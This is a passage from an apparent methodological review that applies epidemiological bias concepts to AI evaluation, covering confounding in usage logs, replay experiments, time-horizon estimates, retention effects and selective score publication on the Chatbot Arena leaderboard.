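Overall, maintainers accepted 77.9% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex and 61.6% of those from Devin, an agent made by Cognition. The mix of tasks does not fully explain this gap, since Codex also led on bug fixes alone, 83.0% to 45.6%. Devin did better on changes to tests, 64.7% to 59.6%, but that difference may be due to chance. Of 64 comparisons between agents within a task type, only six remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and all six were for bug fixes or new features.

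Timing explains more of the gap. The Devin data began in December 2024 and the Codex data in May 2025, and Devin's acceptance rate rose over the period. When Pinna and colleagues used only the 11 weeks in which all five agents were active, the difference between Codex and Devin shrank from about 16 percentage points to 12. The remaining 12 points could still reflect differences in users' skill or in the habits of particular projects, which the study did not control for.

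### Correcting a log when the reason is on record

Software routers can produce much stronger confounding than users do, because the developer may have built them to send hard requests to the larger model. Suppose a log contains 2,000 requests, half of them easy and half hard, with these results:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
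| Hard requests | 480 of 800 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All requests, raw rate | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Standardised to an even mix | 77.5% | 65% |

The large model is better on both kinds of request, yet its raw success rate is 13 points lower because most of its requests were hard. **Standardisation** removes the error by giving both models the same mix. The analyst takes each model's success rate on each kind of request and averages these rates, weighting each kind by its share of the target population:

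E[Y(a)] = Σₓ P(X = x) × E[Y | A = a, X = x]

The notation is as before, and X, which stands for whatever drove the choice, is difficulty here. The large model's result is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, and the small model's is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. The large model is better by 12.5 points, and the raw comparison was wrong by 25.5 points.

**Inverse-probability weighting** reaches the same answer by another route. The analyst estimates how likely each request was to go to the model that received it, which is its propensity score, and divides by that probability:

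E[Y(a)] = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1(Aᵢ = a) × Yᵢ ÷ P(A = a | Xᵢ)

The term 1(Aᵢ = a) is 1 if request i went to model a and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only that model's requests. An easy request had a 20% chance of going to the large model, so each one that did counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar requests that went to the small model. A hard request had an 80% chance, so each one that went to the large model counts 1.25 times. The large model's weighted successes are 190 ÷ 0.2 + 480 ÷ 0.8 = 1,550 out of 2,000, or 77.5%. The small model's are 720 ÷ 0.8 + 80 ÷ 0.2 = 1,300, or 65%.

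Both methods work only if each model has received some requests of every kind. If the router sends every hard request to the large model, as in the earlier example, the log has no data on how the small model handles hard requests. Standardisation then lacks one of the success rates it requires, and weighting would have to divide by zero. A developer can prevent this by making the router choose at random for a small share of requests and recording the probabilities it used.

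Real requests aren't labelled "easy" or "hard", and their text has too many features for a table. Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning for such data. The analyst trains one model to predict the outcome of a request and another to predict which AI model will receive it, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are related. This method handles complicated data better than a table, but it still adjusts only for what the log contains.

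### When nobody recorded the reason

If the log above did not record difficulty, the analyst would have a single group of 2,000 requests, 1,000 for each model. Every request would get the same weight, and both methods would return the raw rates of 67% and 80%.

Adjusting for a rough record of difficulty may not be enough either. Suppose the log has a difficulty label that is correct for 80% of requests, regardless of which model received them or whether it succeeded. Standardising by this label gives success rates of 69.8% for the large model and 76.0% for the small one, so the small model still appears better. The adjustment has removed only about a quarter of the bias, but an analyst who saw the gap narrow from 13 points to 6 might well think it had removed most of it.

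*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in a different kind of AI evaluation, where the cause was selection rather than model choice. It examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Such tests can mislead if they keep only the problems that the model answered correctly. The result for the whole set was 50.7%. Weighting the correctly answered problems by their number of steps gave 56.4% or 55.5%, depending on how the weights were estimated. This removed 23% or 34% of the gap between the unweighted result for those problems and the result for the whole set.

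Whether a log contains the reason for choosing a model depends largely on who or what chose it. A router can use only its inputs, so a log that stores all of them contains everything that influenced the choice. A person may pick the large model because a deadline is close, a mistake would be expensive, or the small model has just failed on the same problem. The channelling entry describes a medical version of the last case, in which patients get an alternative therapy after the standard one has failed. The request might look identical in the log when it goes to the small model and then to the large one, although the small model's failure is good evidence that the request is hard.

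Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove confounding. They probably are for a router that users can't override, if the log is complete, but there is little reason to expect this when people choose the model. The Catalogue's advice has the same limit, because nobody can control for an unknown confounder. In its example, a study of two types of heart drug used propensity scores to match patients, but may still have matched people who had just had a heart attack with people who only had high blood pressure.

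### A small experiment and replay

Random assignment solves the problem, but it takes the choice of model away from users, so companies tend to keep such experiments small. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, ask what a small experiment can achieve when researchers also have a large log and can replay stored requests on any model. Their causal graph has five variables:

- X, the context, which includes the request and everything else the model receives
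- U, the state of the user, which nobody records
- A, the chosen model
- M, the output, such as a summary
- Y, the score that the output gets, from 0 to 1

The arrows from U to both A and Y create the confounding. The model affects the score only through its output, so arrows run from A to M and from M to Y. No arrow runs from U to M, because a model given the same input behaves the same way whoever is asking.

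An invented example shows why comparing scores for similar outputs doesn't remove the bias in the log. Half of all readers prefer short summaries, scoring them 0.9 and long ones 0.3. The other half score long summaries 0.9 and short ones 0.5. Model A writes a short summary 80% of the time, and model B 10% of the time. If every reader used model A, its average score would be 0.68, against 0.61 for model B. But if readers who prefer short summaries always choose A and the rest always choose B, the averages in the log will be 0.78 for A and 0.86 for B, so the worse model ranks first. Comparing only short summaries doesn't help, because A's are all scored by readers who prefer short summaries and B's by readers who prefer long ones.

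Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions, which the table restates with an example of how each could fail.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1: randomisation | Chance alone decides the model in the experiment | Users can switch back to their favourite |
| A2: valid replay | Replay produces the outputs that the model would have produced in use, and the experiment covers outputs of the same kinds | The developer has since changed the model |
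| A3: consistent outcomes | The same output would get the same score from the same user in the log, in the experiment and if everyone used one model | Users score more harshly when they know they are in a test |
| A4: no hidden influence on the output | Given the context and the model, the user's unrecorded state does not affect the output | The user's later messages shape the answer |
| A5: matching contexts | The requests in the experiment represent the target population | The experiment includes only one group of customers |

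Leaving out a direct arrow from A to Y is also an assumption. It would fail if users scored an answer more generously because they could see a famous model's name on it.

The theorem defines a scoring rule, r\*(x, m), as the average score that output m receives in context x in the experiment. The value of model a in that context is the average of r\* over the outputs that the model produces in replay:

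q(x, a) = E[r\*(x, M)], with M drawn by replaying model a on x

Averaging q over all contexts gives μ(a), the model's overall value if everyone used it. The proof takes four steps.

1. Randomisation (A1) means that users' hidden states do not affect which model they get, and A4 means that those states do not affect the output either. The people who score a given output in the experiment are therefore typical of users in that context, and r\* is free of confounding.
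2. Because of A3, the same scoring rule applies if everyone uses model a.
3. Because of A2, replay supplies the right mix of outputs for each model, and averaging their scores gives q(x, a).
4. Because of A5, averaging q over the contexts in the experiment gives the value for the target population.

In the invented example, a random half of the people who see a short summary like short summaries, so r\* is 0.7 for short summaries and 0.6 for long ones. In replay, model A writes short summaries 80% of the time, which gives the correct value of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68.

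The proof does not use the log. Jin and Syrgkanis use it only afterwards, to make estimates less noisy, so it does not have to be free of confounding. Replay is less essential than it appears from the theorem, because in a randomised experiment the plain average score of each model already estimates its value. Replay mainly lets researchers use each score more than once, since a score for one model's short summary also helps them to value similar summaries from the other models.

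### How the methods performed

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining the data. In the summarisation test, 20 systems had each summarised 48 difficult news articles, and a model judge had scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Each method recommended a system for articles it had not seen. Regret measures how far, on average, the recommended system's score fell below that of the best system for the article. The table gives the regret for three of the methods, averaged over 30 runs. A label is a score from the randomised experiment.

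| Method | 2,000 log entries, 20 labels | 2,000 log entries, 200 labels | 20,000 log entries, 20 labels | 20,000 log entries, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

With 20 labels and 2,000 log entries, the biased log gave better recommendations than the unbiased experiment. This is not very surprising, because 20 labels shared among 20 systems is an average of one each. With 200 labels, the experiment was slightly better. The differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of them must be noise, because the experiment-only method never uses the log but its regret at 20 labels was 0.0170 in one set of runs and 0.0140 in the other.

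Regret also doesn't capture all bias, because an error that raises every system's score equally does not change which system is recommended. Jin and Syrgkanis separately measured the typical error in each system's estimated average score, using 20,000 log entries. The log-only method had an error of 0.0479. Correcting its estimate with randomised labels reduced the error to 0.0459 with 100 labels and 0.0310 with 800. The experiment-only method had an error of 0.1092 with 100 labels and 0.0604 with 800. These results suggest that a biased log can be useful when labels are scarce, especially if there are enough of them to correct it.

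The log-only method lost its advantage when the researchers changed how they turned the judge's ratings into a score. In the first version, four simulated types of user weighted the four qualities somewhat differently. In the second, each type cared almost entirely about the qualities it valued most, and only excellent summaries scored well. Average regret rose to 0.0376 for the experiment-only method, 0.0423 for the pooled method and about 0.048 for the log-only method. One likely reason is that the users now disagreed more, which makes learning from a self-selected group more damaging. In a second test, on fixing software bugs, the best method again depended on the scoring, particularly on how much weight it gave to whether the fix worked.

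Jin and Syrgkanis used real summaries and real ratings from the judge, but they simulated the logs by inventing types of user and a rule for how each type chose a system. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025), a paper on training routers on logs, also used simulated logs. It started from datasets containing every model's response to each prompt and kept one response per prompt. Simulation lets researchers check their answers against the truth, but it can't show how strongly users' choices distort a real log. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

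Conversations with several turns are a more basic problem because they break assumption A4. The user's knowledge and patience shape each new message, so the user's hidden state affects the final output. Replay can't supply the messages that the same person would have sent to a different model, which rules out a lot of ordinary use. In Anthropic's June report, chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post or an article had a median of 13 rounds. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt, so the method might suit some agents better than chatbots, provided that researchers can also restore the files and tools the agent was using.

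### Verdicts on the two entries

Confounding by indication applies unchanged when users choose the model. The causal diagram is the same as when a router chooses, and the medical remedies still work. Evaluators can assign models at random, or adjust for the reason behind the choice if it was recorded. For single requests, they can also use replay.

Channelling bias also affects usage logs, because users or routers choose a model based on a request's difficulty in the same way that prescribers choose a drug based on a patient's prognosis. The larger model looks worse when it gets the harder requests, and better when skilled users prefer it.

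## Usage logs and the people and tasks missing from them

Standardisation and weighting can correct a comparison between models, but only for the requests in the log. Neither can add tasks that people never brought to the model or users who stopped using it.

### Three entries on who is in the data

**Volunteer bias** occurs when people who volunteer for a study differ from the population it is meant to describe. According to the Catalogue of Bias entry *Volunteer bias*, volunteers tend to be better educated and of higher social class, and the bias can occur at any stage of a study, not just recruitment. In a trial of probiotics for preventing childhood allergies, the most deprived families were more likely to be lost to follow-up by six months and by two years. Mothers who were interested in probiotics were more likely to attend the research clinics.

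The Catalogue of Bias entry ***Ascertainment bias*** applies the name to any way of collecting data that makes some members of the target population more likely than others to appear in the results. In one of its examples, a database showed less Alzheimer's disease among heavier users of statins. A critic pointed out that people need to see a doctor to be diagnosed, and that statin use may be linked to how often they go. But people on statins probably see doctors more often. If so, doctors would diagnose a larger share of their Alzheimer's cases, and the bias would hide part of any benefit rather than create a false one.

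**Prevalence-incidence bias**, also called Neyman bias, affects studies of existing cases, which miss patients who have already died or recovered. Leaving out the deaths makes a disease look milder, while leaving out the recoveries makes it look more severe. The Catalogue of Bias entry *Prevalence-incidence (Neyman) bias* gives the example of a hospital study of pneumonia that misses everyone who died before admission. Sackett's Framingham example, about cholesterol and heart disease, also illustrates it. The editors found no formal studies of how much ascertainment bias or prevalence-incidence bias changes results.

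### How long a task can the model handle?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, times them, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length. The result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about two hours.

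Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, looked for the same quantity in real use. They sampled a million conversations from the Claude.ai website and a million records from Anthropic's API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. Both samples came from one week in November 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 accounted for most of the use.

| Source | Who chose the tasks | How the model worked | Source of task lengths | Length at 50% success |
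|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests | METR | Alone, over many steps | Mostly timed professionals | About 2 hours |
| API records | Developers and businesses | One prompt, one response | Claude's estimates | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | Users of the website | Conversations of any length | Claude's estimates | About 19 hours |

In a shorter summary of the report, Anthropic (2026) offers two explanations for the differences. One is "a form of selection bias", because users bring tasks they are confident will work. The other is that users can split a long task into smaller steps and correct the model as it works. Anthropic can't see this kind of help in the API sample, because it can't link one request to the next.

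Either explanation would lead to high success rates in the log. Suppose the model, working alone, would succeed on 50% of the more suitable half of ten-hour tasks and 10% of the other half, or 30% overall. In one office, people bring only the more suitable half and accept the first answer. In another, they bring every task, and their corrections raise the success rate from 30% to 50%. Both logs show 50% success on ten-hour tasks. If managers told everyone to use the model for every task, success would fall to 30% in the first office and stay at 50% in the second.

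To write this down, let Y(1) be the outcome of a task when a person helps the model, Y(0) the outcome when it works alone, and S = 1 mean that somebody brought the task to the model. The gap between the log and a test of the model alone on all tasks has two parts:

E[Y(1) | S = 1] − E[Y(0)] = (E[Y(1) | S = 1] − E[Y(0) | S = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | S = 1] − E[Y(0)])

The first bracket is the benefit of help, and the second is the effect of selection. Both contain E[Y(0) | S = 1], the model's success without help on the tasks people brought. Conversation logs do not record this quantity, so more conversations would not separate the two effects.

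An experiment could separate the benefit of a worker's help from the effect of which tasks workers choose to give the model. Researchers would ask a sample of workers to list their coming tasks and mark the ones they would give to the model. The model would then attempt a random selection from the whole list, and researchers would randomly assign each selected task to be done with the worker's help or without it. Comparing helped with unhelped attempts would measure the benefit of help, and comparing the marked tasks with the rest would measure selection. METR's current tests can't replace this experiment because, as METR (2026) acknowledges, none of the tasks involves an extended exchange with a person.

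Appel and colleagues note that a log overstates a model's ability if users avoid tasks they expect the model to fail. A log could also understate it, because some users may do the easy tasks themselves and give the model only the hard ones. Users may give a better model harder work, in which case the log might show no improvement.

The three figures are also less precise than they look. METR's error bars have typically run from about half the estimate to about twice it, so its two hours may not really differ from the 3.5 hours in the API records. The 3.5 hours also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Appel and colleagues fitted their line to types of task, apparently giving rare types as much weight as common ones. A straight line fitted to individual records would cross 50% at less than 1.7 hours, because it has to pass through the averages for all API records, which were 49% success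 and a task length of 1.7 hours.

The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation. Success on Claude.ai fell so slowly with task length that the fitted line reaches 50% only when extended beyond the data, and a small error in its slope would move the crossing point by hours. The figure comes from people working with Claude on tasks they chose, so it doesn't measure the length of task that Sonnet 4.5 can do alone.

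### Why experienced users succeed more often

The people in a log are also a selected group. In Anthropic's March data, users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded more often than newer users, by about 5 percentage points before adjustment and 4 after adjustment for all controls. Anthropic suggested that people may learn to use Claude better with practice.

The controls are **fixed effects**, which give each category in the data its own baseline. In simplified form, the regression is:

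success = β × (signed up at least six months ago) + task baseline + model baseline + use baseline + country baseline + error

One of the task categories is corporate financial analysis. If this work is easy for Claude, the category's baseline accounts for that, and β measures only the difference between newer and older users who asked for financial analysis. The same applies to models, countries and types of use, such as work or personal.

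Fixed effects do not remove differences within a category. Two users may both ask for a company valuation, but one may be working on a textbook exercise and the other from inconsistent accounts. More experienced users may also have been better at writing instructions before they first used Claude. A separate baseline for each user would remove such stable differences, but it requires data on the same person at different levels of experience. Anthropic's sample covered a single week in February 2026, when almost every user was in only one of the two experience groups.

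Fixed effects also can't correct for the absence of people who have quit, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not observe them. To see how much this could matter, suppose 1,000 people sign up, all with similar tasks, and nobody improves with practice.

| | Signed up | Success rate | Still active a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at instructing the model | 500 | 80% | 450 |
| Less good | 500 | 60% | 150 |
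| Everyone | 1,000 | 70% at sign-up, 75% a year later | 600 |

If everyone still active has the same number of conversations, their success rate is (450 × 80% + 150 × 60%) ÷ 600 = 75%. A new group of the same kind would have a rate of 70%. The 5-point gap comes entirely from people leaving, and task baselines would not remove it. The retention rates are made up, so the example shows only that quitting could produce a gap of this size.

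The error could also run in the other direction. Anthropic reports that programming work has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, which includes traffic from Claude Code. If the most skilled users moved with it, the experienced users left on the website would look worse than the full group that originally signed up.

Early adopters may also have been different from the start. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. The Catalogue of Bias lists differences between early and late recruits under chronological bias. Anthropic's controls account for early adopters bringing different kinds of task, but not for differences in skill.

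### Why this is not immortal time bias

Users in Anthropic's sample had to stay for six months to count as experienced. This requirement creates an error that resembles immortal time bias but is distinct from it.

Immortal time bias requires a follow-up period in which members of the exposed group cannot have the outcome. The Catalogue of Bias entry *Immortal time bias* cites studies that counted people with chronic lung disease as treated from the day they left hospital if they filled a prescription for inhaled steroids within 90 days. The rate ratio of 0.66 favoured the steroids, but it rose to 0.79 when a researcher counted the time before the prescription as untreated.

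Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley, in *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?*, found the same error in a claim that winners live almost four years longer. Without the error, the advantage was closer to one year and was not statistically significant.

Anthropic measured whether conversations in one particular week succeeded, and did not follow anyone over time. Both new and experienced users could fail that week, and the six months before it did not count towards anybody's success rate. The comparison has prevalence-incidence bias because it includes only people who were still users that week.

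Immortal time bias could distort a study of how long people keep using a product. Suppose an analyst counts from sign-up and finds that people who took a training course stayed longer. Anyone who took the course in their third month must already have stayed until then, so the course would appear to help even if it had no effect. The analyst could avoid this by counting from the date of the course and comparing those who took it with people who had not taken it but had been users for just as long by that date.

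### Following users from sign-up

The usual remedy for prevalence-incidence bias is to study new cases instead of existing ones. A company would take everyone who signed up in a given week, record their success from the first conversation, and report at each later date how many were still active. It could then compare the later results of users who stayed with their earlier ones, and check whether those who left had been failing more often. It could also pay a random sample of users who left to come back and attempt a standard set of tasks.

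The closest 2026 study is *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, in which Hicke and Tomlinson analysed 812,650 conversations between 11,905 people and Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, from April to September 2024. The data did not show which conversation was each person's first, so the researchers excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months and treated the rest as new.

Individual users' rate of completed tasks rose by only 0% to 2% over their time with the chatbot, while the rate across all users rose about three times as much. The difference came from new users, who behaved differently from those who had joined earlier. People who became heavy users also completed more tasks from the beginning, so practice did not explain most of their advantage.

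These results suggest that much of Anthropic's gap comes from who joined early and who stayed, but they are not conclusive. The study covers a chatbot and its users from 2024, and an AI model labelled each task as complete or incomplete. Two people who checked a sample of conversations often chose different labels from the model's and from each other's, and a measure this noisy could miss real learning. Hicke and Tomlinson also left out people active on fewer than four days when they measured change over time. Their study follows users from roughly the right starting point, but it provides little evidence about those who left early.

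Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that people settle into habits within a few sessions, and that those whose early requests were more varied went on to use the chatbot for longer. They studied 7,955 users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, after dropping everyone with three or fewer sessions. This removed 71,879 of 211,414 sessions. At three sessions each at most, those must have come from at least 23,960 users, about three times as many as the study kept. (WildChat identifies users by internet address, so some of them may be the same people.)

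*Living with AI Companions* (2026) does better at accounting for people who quit, although it concerns well-being rather than task success. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and later invited those who had agreed to further contact to take a second survey. People who had stopped using the service stayed in the analysis, with their use recorded as zero. But participants had to have used the service for more than a month to join, so the study missed the earliest quitters, and only 37.1% completed the second survey.

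Employers' records offer another way to follow people, because they can include workers who do not use a tool. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Fixed differences between people cannot explain that rise, but other changes at the same time, such as better models, could. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because by August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

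### How far one company's users can represent anyone else

Even a complete record of Claude's users would describe only people who chose Claude. Use was becoming more concentrated by country. In February 2026, 20 countries accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% three months earlier. The range of tasks was widening, with the ten most common falling from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations.

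Anthropic's June report compares Claude users who answered a survey with American workers. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees. Such work made up a similar share of Claude's use. Managers made up 23% of respondents and 7% of employees. Women made up 12% of the roughly 9,700 respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude, a group that excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population.

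Weighting can correct a known imbalance, and sometimes the correction is small. In the November 2025 data, requests to write or fix software were 15% of Claude.ai conversations and succeeded 61% of the time, against 67% for all conversations, so the other conversations averaged about 68%. Weighting software requests down to 4% of conversations, to match the share of jobs that are in computing, would raise the overall success rate by less than one percentage point.

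Weighting cannot show how well Claude would work for people who don't use it. An analyst can count each nurse in the log several times, but those nurses chose to use Claude and may be more comfortable with computers than their colleagues. The log also contains only the tasks they thought Claude would be useful for.

WildChat gave users free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, through a website popular with AI developers. Hicke and Tomlinson compared these users with Bing Copilot users. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. More active users completed more tasks in Copilot, but this pattern was much weaker in WildChat. A convenience sample can therefore distort the relationship between two variables as well as the averages, although poor identification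 of WildChat users may explain part of the weaker pattern.

Some people and tasks are recorded in the log but left out of the published results. To protect privacy, Appel and colleagues removed combinations of country and task with very few conversations or accounts, and they reported a group of similar requests only if it contained at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. These rules are reasonable, but they make unusual work and small countries less visible.

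### Verdicts on the four entries

Volunteer bias takes a different form in usage logs, because people choose whether to use a product rather than whether to join a study, and they also choose which tasks to use it for. The Catalogue's remedies, such as promising anonymity to raise participation, would not bring in the missing users or tasks, so evaluators need to sample people and tasks from the target population. The Catalogue's entry on volunteer bias applies unchanged to user surveys and to collections such as WildChat, where people agree to share their data.

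The definition of ascertainment bias applies to usage logs unchanged, because it covers any data in which some members of the target population are more likely to appear than others. The remedy is still to choose whom to include without favouring some of them. The term is most useful for errors caused by filters and recording rules, since the catalogue's other entries describe people's own choices more precisely.

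Prevalence-incidence bias also affects usage logs in the same way as health studies. A sample of current users misses people who have quit, just as a sample of current patients misses those who have died or recovered. Studies can avoid this by following users from their first use, just as medical studies start with new cases.

Immortal time bias affects studies of how long people keep using a product in the same way it affects observational health studies, but it does not affect comparisons of success rates in a single week, because these involve no follow-up.

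## Public leaderboards and incident databases

Companies mostly keep their usage logs private, so outsiders who want to compare AI systems often turn to public leaderboards, which rank models by visitors' votes, or to incident databases, which collect reports of harm. Anyone may contribute to either, so both are convenience samples. Leaderboard operators can at least choose which models people compare, while the editors of an incident database can record only events that somebody has already made public.

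### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which university researchers launched in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The visitor sees the models' names only after voting (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes.

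The site picks the models at random, so visitors can't send their hardest problems to the larger one. This prevents confounding by indication, which is a major advantage over usage logs.

A raw win rate could still mislead, since a model that met weak opponents would win more often. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. Each AI model m has a strength ξₘ, and the probability that m beats model k is:

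P(m beats k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ξₖ − ξₘ))

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points. Two equally strong models each win half of their contests against each other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

The method assumes unbiased sampling, meaning that the votes used to score a model are typical of the votes it would get. Models don't need equal numbers of votes. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, and Chiang and colleagues correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, which works well here because Arena sets the probability of showing each pair. Weighting can't correct the scores if developers see a model's results before deciding whether to publish them.

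### Publishing the best of many scores

Reporting bias occurs when people publish or withhold a result because of what it shows. A drug company that runs five trials and publishes only the most favourable one misleads its readers, even if each trial was sound. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the Arena leaderboard allowed something similar. Several of them worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

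*The Leaderboard Illusion* traced 27 unreleased models on Arena to Meta and ten to Google, but none to a university. The evidence came from 5,864 battles, as Arena calls its contests, collected from January to March 2025, in which the anonymous models were asked who had made them. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

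If a developer tests N variants and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be higher than a typical variant's:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the measured score of variant k. The inequality holds whenever N is at least two and the scores vary, but the size of the gain depends on how much they vary. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation. They report about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from twenty in their account of the simulation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation would have to be about 65 points for the larger gain and 27 for the smaller. The smaller figure is probably a correction, since Arena had objected to the larger one.

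Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Publishing only the higher score would gain 8.5 points over the average for the first pair and 19 points for the second.

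### The operators' reply and the current rules

Arena replied that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of variance. Its own simulation, based on real votes, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, but this doesn't answer the objection. Chance produced the 17-point gap between the copies, and a developer who can choose which score to publish can benefit from such gaps.

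The operators make a better point in the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*. Variants may score differently because some are better or because some were lucky, and only luck makes a published score too high. If a developer releases the variant that is actually best, users get a better model. This is a good defence if the ranking is meant to estimate how often voters prefer the published model, but it is weaker if readers use the ranking to judge which company generally builds better models, because a company that tests 27 variants and publishes the best will tend to outrank an equally good company that tests one.

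Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a score, though it typically collects more. Chance variation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so a chance gain of 11 points at 3,000 votes would be about 19 points at 1,000. A model with a 19-point lead wins only about 53% of contests, but that lead is enough to pass several models where scores are close.

In October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. If a developer later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores, cap the number of private variants (they suggested three at a time) and publish a list of retired models. Arena now publishes the list,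 but its rules include neither the ban nor the cap.

New votes are a good remedy because luck in the old votes doesn't affect them, but combining the two only dilutes the error. An 11-point error from 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 more. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the error. Arena has restricted votes by date at least once. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

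The released model may also differ from the one that voters saw. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers who want a leaderboard score before a model's general release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

### Unequal sampling and self-selected voters

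Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. The highest daily share for any Google or OpenAI model was 34% of the collected battles, compared with 3.4% for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. These figures exaggerate the usual gap, because they are maximums from days when only 100 to about 200 battles were collected. Over a longer period, Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%.

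Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience. The April 2026 version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still mentioned extra sampling of new and leading models, but the October version refers only to "adjustments".

Weighting should prevent unequal sampling from biasing the scores directly, but a model that appears rarely has a less precise score. Its developer also sees fewer of the visitors' prompts, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that a model had judged the wins, so the experiment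 doesn't show how much human votes would change. It does suggest that a model can get better at answering Arena's prompts without improving more generally.

A retired model gets no votes on newer prompts, so weighting can't update its score. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50%, so a retired model that was unusually good at Russian may now have a score that is too low.

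*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Individual voters also became harsher, so new voters can't fully explain the rise. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Rankings therefore seem more stable than absolute ratings, although an average over many pairs could hide changes for individual models.

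The voters are also unrepresentative, which random pairing doesn't fix. They are volunteers, disproportionately software developers, and they write the prompts as well as judge the answers. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. A model that wins fairly among these voters might not be the one nurses or lawyers would prefer.

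In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles between two randomly chosen models. It found that a model had an advantage when the earlier replies in the chat came from a model made by the same organisation. Without a correction, this would have favoured companies whose models people already used in chats. Arena added one term to the Bradley-Terry formula to remove this advantage and another to remove voters' preference for the answer on the left.

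### When the data include only failures

Arena also ranks agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Until October 2026, one of its measures was how quickly an agent recovered from a command-line error. Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command because the old measure ignored error-free sessions and so gave agents no credit for avoiding errors.

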